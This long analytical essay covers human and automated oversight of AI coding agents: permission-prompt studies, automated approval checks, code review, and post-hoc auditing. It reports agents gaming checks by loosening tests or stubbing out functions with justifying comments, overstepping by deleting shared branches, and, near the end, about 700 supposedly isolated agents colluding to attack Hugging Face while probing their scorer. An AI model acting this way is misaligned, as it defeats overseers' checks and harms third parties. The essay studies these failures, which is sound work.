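Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running without interruption. That is a reason to look closely at how the experiment worked, though it does not make Anthropic's figures wrong.

The true rate among people at work may be higher than 13.6%, because the testers were not working on their own code. Programmers have more reason to read a prompt when their own files are at risk, and testers who assume that nothing in a test environment matters have less reason to refuse one. Other features of the study suggest that the true rate could be lower. People are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, whereas many real dangerous commands look like sensible steps towards the goal.

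Each tester saw one planted command, so the experiment measures the group's rate of noticing dangers but not how individuals differ. Everybody might notice about one danger in seven, or one person in seven might notice nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could find those people and give them the job. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands it used. If it repeated a short list across many testers, the check's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements and could change considerably with another list.

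The largest gap in Anthropic's post is that it gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, either for the testers or for the check. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this experiment. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees. Users refuse only 3% of real prompts, so their false-alarm rate on those prompts can hardly be much above 3%. Neither users nor the check seems to stop many harmless actions, but these figures come from different people, different actions and possibly different versions of the check.

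The day after the August announcement, the developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that asking people to confirm every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Both reactions seem right. None of the objections comes close to explaining a gap of 75 percentage points. Even if programmers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. The experiment is good evidence that people stop few dangerous commands when they are prompted in the ordinary way, but weaker evidence that the check would stop 89% of the dangerous actions agents attempt in practice.

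### Letting a model approve instead

The model behind the automated check reviews an action only if no fixed rule has already decided whether to allow it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway it. It checks whether the user authorised the action and whether the action could do harm. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

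When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt by the agent and takes no human time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic built the check in two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17%. The tests used only 52 dangerous actions, taken from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

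In that post, Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, it reported that automatic mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The two statements are compatible because the August comparison was with typical users, and the experiment suggests that few users review actions carefully.

Anthropic has also had outside firms test the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of Apollo's attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. It also improved on the part of the test set that Apollo had withheld, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the check to attacks Anthropic had seen.

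In a second commissioned test, Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in automatic mode. But with approval bypassed altogether, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models resisted nearly all of them without the check, so the test provides little evidence of how much the check helps.

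*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 81.0%, much higher than Anthropic's 17%. The 81.0% comes from an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which the paper describes as a different workload from the everyday use behind Anthropic's figure.

Anthropic examined sessions from everyday use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, on accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, a level that covers deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic mode.

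These figures are observational. At the time, users had to opt in to automatic mode, and those who did may have been more experienced or may have avoided using it on live systems.

The percentages also depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. For example, serious unrequested harm might occur in 24 of 10,000 manual sessions and 24 of 10,000 automatic ones. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in automatic mode, even though harm is equally common in both. The comparison could equally be biased against automatic mode, because it lets agents work for longer stretches, which gives them more chances to do harm in a single session.

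### Choosing which cases a person sees

Automatic mode mostly takes the person out of action approval. Under selective escalation, she still approves actions, but only the ones that software refers to her. This filtering raises the share of dangerous actions among those she has to judge. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and that the filter performs as well as Anthropic's check did in the company's own tests, missing 17% of dangerous actions and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. It would refer about 48 actions to the supervisor, about 8 of them dangerous. About one request in six would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand if she reviewed every action, so she would have a much better reason to read each request.

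Cursor's Auto-review works partly in this way. Lists of permitted commands and a sandbox handle most actions. A small model judges the rest by their possible consequences and what the user asked for, and it can open a file before deciding, which helps with commands like "python script.py". Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The drop may be smaller than these figures suggest, and is hard to measure, because the 40% is a share of actions at certain firms and the 7% is a share of chats among all users of the feature.

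Most blocks probably never reach a person. If 4% of checked actions are blocked, a chat with ten checked actions has a 34% chance of at least one block. If the user is interrupted in only 7% of chats, either the typical chat contains very few checked actions or the agent usually finds another way after a block, which Gomes and McPeak say often happens.

The interruption figures were published without a catch rate, so they don't show whether the filter works, because a filter that stopped nothing would interrupt nobody. Cursor did test for misses, using 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions. It added invented dangerous cases because real ones were too scarce. It also ran the same case several times. If the filter allowed it six times and blocked it four, for example, the developers usually took this as a sign that their rules were unclear.

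*READY*, a method for deciding how much human review an agent needs, makes the relation between filter and reviewer explicit. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried it on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen agent systems answered the questions and were required to state their confidence in each verdict as a percentage. If the confidence reached a threshold, the verdict stood. If not, the case counted as one for a person to review. With *e* as the share of cases reviewed, *a* as the accuracy of the verdicts that nobody reviews, and *h* as the accuracy of those that a person does review,

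*reliability = (1 − e) × a + e × h*

Chatrath and colleagues set the threshold for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The target was 76% correct verdicts, and a system passed only if the lower end of its margin of error, not just its average, was above that.

Two of the systems, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 met the target with human review of 29.6% of cases, while GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2%, about a third more. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5 had given the right one higher confidence 68% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. Across the 16 systems, this ability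 was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a company cannot tell from an agent's test scores how much supervision it will need.

The two percentages are not exact minimums, because with this much review Sonnet 5 reached about 86% reliability and GPT-5.4 about 83%, both well above the target. Part of the excess came from a built-in safety margin, and part came from the limited set of confidence values each system gave, since a threshold can only separate values that a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

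A more serious limitation is that no person reviewed any of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of the referred cases right, and they state that their results depend on this assumption. They calculate that, for the system not to fail, reviewers would need to get at least 67.7% of referred cases right with Sonnet 5 and at least 80.5% with GPT-5.4. If a reviewer simply confirms whatever the agent wrote, reliability drops back to that of the agent alone, which was too low. The experiment with the 1,053 testers is a reason not to take the 90% figure for granted, although judging a medical record is a very different task from answering a prompt.

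The method is also simplest to apply to finished work. A verdict about a patient is complete before anyone decides whether to review it, so researchers can try many thresholds on the same records. If a person steps in halfway through a task, the agent's later actions change, so researchers have to run or simulate the task again for each threshold.

### When the filter lets a fault through

A supervisor, however skilled, cannot catch a fault in a case that never reaches her. The READY figures imply that, of the 375 cases in the test half, 264 of Sonnet 5's verdicts went through without review, and about 43 of those were wrong. For GPT-5.4, 228 went through without review, and about 50 were wrong. The system met its target, yet with either model more than one in ten of the 375 verdicts was an error that no person had seen.

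Faulty actions that a filter lets through are also hard to discover. Nobody learns of them until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then, whereas a reviewer can see when the filter has referred a harmless action to her. A company that studies only the referred actions can measure how often its filter raises false alarms, but not how many faulty actions it misses. To find that out, the company has to have people check a random sample of what the filter let through.

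A filter's mistakes can also recur on a larger scale than one person's, because any weakness is present in every session of every customer who uses that version. An inattentive programmer affects only her own sessions, and a colleague might have noticed what she missed. The company can fix the filter for everyone at once, but only after somebody notices the weakness.

What the filter selects for also matters. READY's case study used the agent's confidence, which gives some indication of how likely an error is but not of how much harm it would do. Cursor and Anthropic look mainly for harmful actions, but much faulty work involves none. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, most of the original faults were wrong decisions or invented facts. The agent that loosens a test until it passes also produces faulty work without taking a harmful action, since editing a test file is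 an ordinary, reversible step that a supervisor would probably approve if asked.

### Wider use, and the cases left to people

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps, on its main individual and team plans. It said it had tested the mode internally and with outside attackers before making it the default in Claude Code, but its published figures cover only that product. People also use the other apps for work other than programming. A miss rate that is acceptable in coding may not be acceptable there, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file but nobody can take back an email after sending it.

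Anthropic warns in its documentation that automatic mode "does not guarantee safety", and in its August announcement it recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. Users can also write rules that force a prompt for particular commands even in automatic mode. With such a rule, a programmer could make the agent ask before each release to customers and otherwise see hardly any prompts.

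People caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Falling back on human approval for the most dangerous actions therefore makes sense only if a person does much better when she has chosen in advance which actions need her approval, knows the system they affect and rarely has to answer a prompt. That is plausible, but none of the 1,053 testers was in that position.

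## Reading the output line by line

Approval prompts miss faults that involve no dangerous action, such as a loosened test, so somebody has to find them in the finished code. Line-by-line review covers all the code in principle, but its effectiveness depends on how many faults the reviewer notices and whether she can keep up with the agent.

### What a reviewer does with a change

Programmers reviewed one another's code long before agents existed, and the steps are much the same now. The reviewer opens the diff, reads its description, and works out what the author was trying to do. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he looks first at the whole change, then at the most important areas it touches, and then at smaller things.

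The reviewer also checks the change against its purpose and the rest of the system. Suppose a shop's program has to refuse orders for zero items, and a test for that refusal is failing. The agent edits the test to accept an empty order as well. The new line is valid code and looks harmless in the diff. To see the fault, the reviewer has to know the rule about empty orders or find it in another file.

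The reviewer may then run the program, preferably with inputs the author did not try. If something is wrong, she asks for a change and reads the new version. Skipping a step saves time but removes a way of finding faults. For example, a reviewer who never works out what the code is for can judge little more than whether it is tidy.

### What reading finds in code that people wrote

Most of what is known about reading code comes from studies of code that people wrote. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described formal inspections in which each participant had a defined role. Teams sorted the faults they found into categories to see which mistakes they kept making. Fagan reported substantial net gains in quality and productivity.

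Later studies compared reading with testing. At NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, inspection found about 3.3 defects per hour of effort and testing about 1.8, according to IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast*, which summarises a 1987 paper by Card, McGarry and Page. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* reports a similar result from another 1987 paper, by Basili and Selby, in which reading code found about 80% more faults per hour than testing.

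These figures are yields per hour, not catch rates. Someone who finds three faults in an hour may have missed one or ten. The yield also depends on how many faults there are to find. If code contains two faults per 1,000 lines, a person reading 400 lines an hour encounters fewer than one fault an hour on average, so she could not match the NASA figure even if she caught every fault.

*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, came closer to measuring a catch rate. It compared several hundred inspections with the results of later testing, and related the effort per thousand lines of code to the inspection's effectiveness. Managers could use the model to set a reading speed and a preparation time. The data would still omit any fault that both the inspectors and the testers missed.

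Early discovery can also save money. An article from the consultancy Process Impact describes a large German company where a defect found in testing cost 14.5 times as much to fix as one found by inspection, and a defect found by a customer cost 68 times as much. Exact numbers vary, according to the article. Part of the difference may arise because the defects that reach customers are harder ones.

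Inspecting code took a lot of work even at the speed people write it. In the 1990s, a typical release of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch added or changed about half a million lines and could require roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants.

Regardless of speed, reading code can reveal faults that testing misses, because a test exposes a fault only if its input triggers it. A reader can notice that a program ignores refunds without entering one. Readers are worse at finding faults that arise between distant pieces of code, or only when events happen in a particular order. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists several such faults from an older version of Sumner's program Bun. In one, the program crashed if somebody reset a compressed data stream while a write to it was still in progress. The code for resetting and the code for writing may each look right, so the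 reader has to imagine both running at once to notice the fault.

### Why an agent's code is harder to review

A developer in the interviews compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time working out code he had not written in order to change something as small as a font size. A colleague can explain the choices behind their code, but the reviewer of an agent's code may be the first person to understand it. The reviewer can ask the agent for its reasons, though one developer said the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time and always stated confidently.

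Volume and repairs both add to the difficulty. When developers asked an agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. If a change has 800 lines and the reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, the first reading takes two hours. If she sends the work back three times and rereads all of it each time, the total is eight hours. She can save most of that time by reading only what changed since the last version, but she may then miss problems that an edit caused in unchanged code.

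Some developers accepted this work when much depended on the code. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly what the code did. Another sometimes reviewed an agent's additions to an existing system more strictly than a person's. They read much less of the code for prototypes and demonstrations, which seems reasonable if nobody will rely on the result. But a prototype can end up in use without anyone going back to read it.

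### Four shortcuts

Most developers did not have time to read everything carefully. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used to review finished work, and regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

Several developers trusted the agreed plan as an account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between. This approach fails if the agent departs from the plan. It also fails if the plan is wrong, because the work will still match it. An agent system can even deliver an answer that its agents did not produce. In 26 of the 58 failed Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues scanned, a content filter shut down the lead agent and the surrounding software issued the final answer instead.

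Some developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One found test results much quicker to review than code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they would never have to look at the code. That would work only if the tests covered everything that mattered, which is hard to guarantee. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines repairs by agents that pass their tests but leave the software insecure. Relying on tests is least reliable when the agent can edit them, because it can loosen a test until the code passes.

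Skimming was a third way to save time. One developer glanced over all the function names in a change and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Both methods can reveal a missing component or a misplaced connection, but they are unlikely to reveal a condition that uses "more than" instead of "at least". A diagram or summary from the agent may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

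Developers also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted that he was no judge of Go. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the output is right, but two agents can misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

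### Thirty-six programmers and the defects they missed

The interviews do not show how often these shortcuts let a fault through. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this in a laboratory. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and faulty code that failed the supplied checks in another two. In the other two, the code was faulty but passed the checks, which the researchers called a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

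Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
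| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked their work beyond what the task required, but in many cases their checks could not have exposed the fault. Some asked the agent to check its own code.

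In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who repaired the defect were only slightly more confident. A manager will therefore learn little by asking a reviewer whether she is sure. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

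Python beginners repaired about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the figures do not show that an extra five minutes of checking would have caught the rest.

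After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they repaired then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to do additional checks, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice may account for part of the gain, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Still, the result suggests that reviewers benefit from learning what they missed, and they seldom find this out in ordinary work.

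Real reviewers could do better or worse than 39%. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he would check important work more carefully. But two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, and each involved a single function. In a long change with few faults, a reviewer has more to read and less reason to suspect a fault. The average also depends heavily on which defects are chosen, because participants repaired 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest one.

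### Half a million lines in eleven days

The agent in that experiment wrote one function at a time. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code runs on it. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner merged the translation after 11 days. His account is not independent, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

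At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading the 535,496 lines of the original code once would take about 1,339 hours, or a little over 33 working weeks of 40 hours. The Rust version had about 780,000 lines by July, which would take about 1,950 hours, or 49 weeks. A careful reader would need to read both to check that the translation matches the original, which comes to nearly 3,300 hours. To finish the Rust alone within the 11 days, about 22 people would have had to read for eight hours a day.

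Sumner relied on other checks. Bun's tests are written in a different language from either version, so the same tests could run against both. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. He reports that he deleted or skipped none of the tests and confirmed by hand that they were running.

At least two other sessions of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the diff but none of the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewing session found that code which had compiled and looked plausible would release the same memory twice.

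Sumner also went through the translation guide, watched the output for problems, and compared "a lot of the code" with the original. When a fault recurred, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing each instance. At one stage, when functions would not compile, Claude was replacing them with empty ones and adding long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewing sessions to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He mostly supervised the process, and read part of the code to check whether the process worked.

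By 8 July, the team had fixed all 19 faults that it knew the translation had introduced. Nobody can calculate a catch rate from these 19, because they are only the faults that someone has noticed. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

A full reading might have caught two of those faults. In one, Claude set an internal storage size to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and left a comment explaining that the number was a placeholder. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit. A person who read the comment would probably have asked about it.

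The other fault was harder to see because the Zig line and its Rust equivalent look almost the same. The line checked a result and, in doing so, added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added. A reader would notice the difference only if she knew this about Rust.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objected to relying on the tests, asking why they had missed so many bugs in the old code if they were good enough to validate a million new lines. The objection is sound as far as the tests go, because they can show that the translation behaves like the original only in the situations they cover. But Sumner had other checks, including Rust's compiler, which rejects many of the memory errors that affected the old version.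 About 4% of the new code, some 27,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot give its usual guarantees. One person could read those lines in less than two weeks at the assumed speed.

The 11 days also understate the time available for reading. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, but the first full release in Rust came on 20 August, with Sumner and colleagues' *Bun 1.4* (2026). Four people could have read 780,000 lines in those 14 weeks. Their corrections would have come in time for people waiting for that release, but users of Claude Code had been running the translated program since June. Prisma, a company that adopted the new version early and found it more reliable, still wanted people to review the code and rework it in pieces small enough for a human to reason about.

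### Whether people must read what machines write

Sumner's partial reading falls between two opposed views of what people should do with machine-written code. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) argues that people need to be able to understand what machines produce as long as we believe that machines cannot be accountable. He expects a machine to review the code before a person sees it, but worries that people will then approve it without thinking.

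Ronacher's most definite suggestion is to slow the flow of code when it arrives faster than people can review it. He describes a project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors. He is not sure this can last. He notes that in the textile industry, responsibility for a bad piece of cloth moved from the individual weaver to the factory, and something similar could happen in software.

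The researcher Martin Monperrus draws the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch in speed. He argues that a colleague can keep up with reviewing the few hundred careful lines of code a competent developer writes in a day, but that a model produces as many in seconds. People who must check all of it become exhausted, cut corners and eventually approve whatever they receive. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he considers it the only stable arrangement for AI to both write and review the code.

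The Bun figures support his arithmetic. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and it would take roughly 195 people, each reading 400 lines an hour, to keep up. People cannot read everything at that speed, but this doesn't justify checking nothing. A person can read the tests, the riskiest parts or a sample, as Sumner did, and the time this takes need not grow with every line the machine writes. The machine's speed is also partly a choice, since a company that generates a year's worth of reading in 11 days can still decide when to release it.

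A person can meet Ronacher's condition of being able to understand a program without having read all of it. In a large company, no single person had read all of the code even when people wrote it. But each part usually had someone who knew it and could explain it when it failed. A team that lets an agent write and review everything may have nobody like that.

The case for leaving review to machines also depends on whether the reviewing machines miss different faults from the ones the writing machine makes. Sumner gave his reviewing sessions a separate view of the code, which should help, but they ran on the same family of models as the machine that wrote it. Both the reviewing sessions and the tests missed the storage-size error. A human reader might catch such errors, although people added little to Anthropic's automated check when they answered permission prompts. To find out whether people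 add more by reading code, researchers could plant faults in agents' changes, let a machine review them first, and count how many of the remaining faults people find.

Until such figures exist, it is probably better to have machines read all the code and people read the parts where a fault would do the most harm. These reviewers need enough time and knowledge to understand those parts, since the laboratory participants often missed defects even in a single function. Under this policy, people no longer review every line, and some faults will reach users in code that no person has read.

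## Auditing the work after it is done

When people read only part of an agent's work before release, some faults take effect unnoticed, and a later audit is the remaining way to find them. Managers often supervise staff this way. A manager might let an employee settle insurance claims alone, then check the totals, the records or a sample of files at the end of the month. An agent supervised like this never has to wait for anyone, and the reviewer can read its work when it suits her. But she finds a wrongly paid claim only after the money has gone out. An audit mostly protects people by limiting how often a fault recurs, so its value depends on how soon the auditor finds the first case and on what changes afterwards.

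### How large a sample has to be

Suppose an agent settles claims and makes a mistake in a share *p* of them. An auditor draws *n* claims at random. If a claim contains a mistake, she notices it with probability *d*, her catch rate. Each claim she opens therefore has a chance of *p* × *d* of producing a catch. She ends up with no catch at all only if every one of the *n* claims fails to produce one, so

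*chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ*

For a 95% chance, the term in *n* has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3 / (*p* × *d*) items because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Share of items that are faulty | Items to audit if she catches every fault she sees | Items to audit if she catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

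The total number of claims hardly matters when the sample is a small fraction of it, but if the total is small, the auditor can stop sooner. For example, if 10 of 10,000 claims are faulty, a perfect auditor needs to check about 2,600 claims instead of 3,000.

The formula also assumes that faults occur independently, which an agent's faults often don't. An agent that misreads a policy rule early in a session will probably misread it on every claim in that session, so an auditor may learn little more from 3,000 claims across 30 sessions than from 30 claims. She would learn more by drawing many sessions at random and reading a few claims from each.

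People easily overrate an audit that finds nothing. If a perfect auditor checks *n* random items and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because a fault rate of 3/*n* or higher would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. After 300 clean claims, the fault rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 mistakes a month for an agent that settles 100,000 claims a month. If the auditor catches only half the faults in her sample, the limit doubles to 2%. She seldom knows her own catch rate, but a company can estimate it by planting faults in her sample.

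Random sampling suits common, minor faults much better than rare, severe ones. If the auditor reads a share *s* of all the work and notices a fault in what she reads with probability *d*, she catches each fault with probability *s* × *d*, and the first fault she catches will on average be number 1 / (*s* × *d*). With 5% coverage and a catch rate of one half, that is the fortieth fault. A company can tolerate 39 underpaid claims that it corrects later, but not 39 deleted customer databases. If only one such deletion happens, the audit has a one-in-40 chance of catching it.

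An auditor looking for severe faults should start with the work that could contain them. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks and makes 10 severe faults, nine of them among the 1,000 tasks in which it deleted data or contacted an outside system. An auditor who reads those 1,000 tasks and catches half of the faults will find four or five. If she reads a random 1,000 tasks instead, she will find a severe fault in about one audit out of 20. She still needs a small random sample, because she may be wrong about which tasks are risky, and only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall fault rate.

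### Reading the action trace

Researchers measured a catch rate close to one half when they asked people to judge an agent's work from its action trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran tasks in Magentic-UI and could see a description of every step, along with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. Participants complained that this trace was long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or looked further only if something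 in it seemed odd.

The second study tried shorter displays. Participants judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the answer's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes a task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display was used with a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. When the steps in a flowchart all look sensible, it is easy to miss that the agent carried one out badly.

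In the third study, 12 new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. They saw the ordinary trace for four tasks and, for the other four, a new display that linked the checklist to the matching places in the trace. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
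| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With so few participants, every effect except the last could be zero, and the interval for the last only just excludes zero. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with both the ordinary trace and the new display. Accuracy rose only because false alarms fell from two to none. The new display may have saved some time, but it did not help people find more faults, and it seems to have made them surer of the answers they wrongly accepted.

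Participants tended to check the parts where they could tell right from wrong, such as sums, and to miss errors elsewhere. They would probably do worse in a real audit, where faults are rarer. Even with a 54% detection rate, an auditor looking for a fault that affects one task in 1,000 would have to read about 5,500 traces for a 95% chance of catching it. At just under four minutes each, this would take nine working weeks, and these tasks were short enough for a person to judge in five minutes.

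Once an auditor recognises a failure, she has to find where it began. Wang and colleagues compared their annotations with earlier human ones for 88 failed runs. In 37 of them, the first fault came before the step that the human annotators had marked as decisive. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have saved that run, so it can differ from the first fault without either label being wrong. But a company that corrects only the decisive step may leave the earlier cause in place, and a different failure may follow.

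### Comparing the agent's account with what happened

An auditor usually starts from the agent's own summary. Comparing it with the log can miss errors, because the log can be wrong too. One participant in the first trace study ordered a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two. Comparing the summary with the log would not have revealed the error, because the two would have matched.

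A log contains both entries that the surrounding software records, such as a command and the system's response, and the agent's own comments about them. The software's entries are better evidence. If the coding agent in the earlier example reports that all tests pass, the auditor can find the test run in the log, confirm that it came after the last edit, and check whether the agent changed any test files. Then she can run the original tests herself. She only needs to check the claims in the summary that would matter if they were false.

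Summaries that software derives from a trace inherit the trace's errors. In the third trace study, the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own reasoning, so participants saw a green check mark beside any requirement that the trace wrongly reported as met. The researchers suspect that these marks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

### What investigators could learn from the Hugging Face records

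Companies can have far larger records than these to review. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research.

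About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A person reading 240 words a minute needs about 52 hours to read one million tokens, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token.

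The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One, for example, described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

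The investigators still found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, reconstructed the order of events, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. To check how complete their records were, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message, by the rule of three up to 3% could still have come from agents whose transcripts they didn't have.

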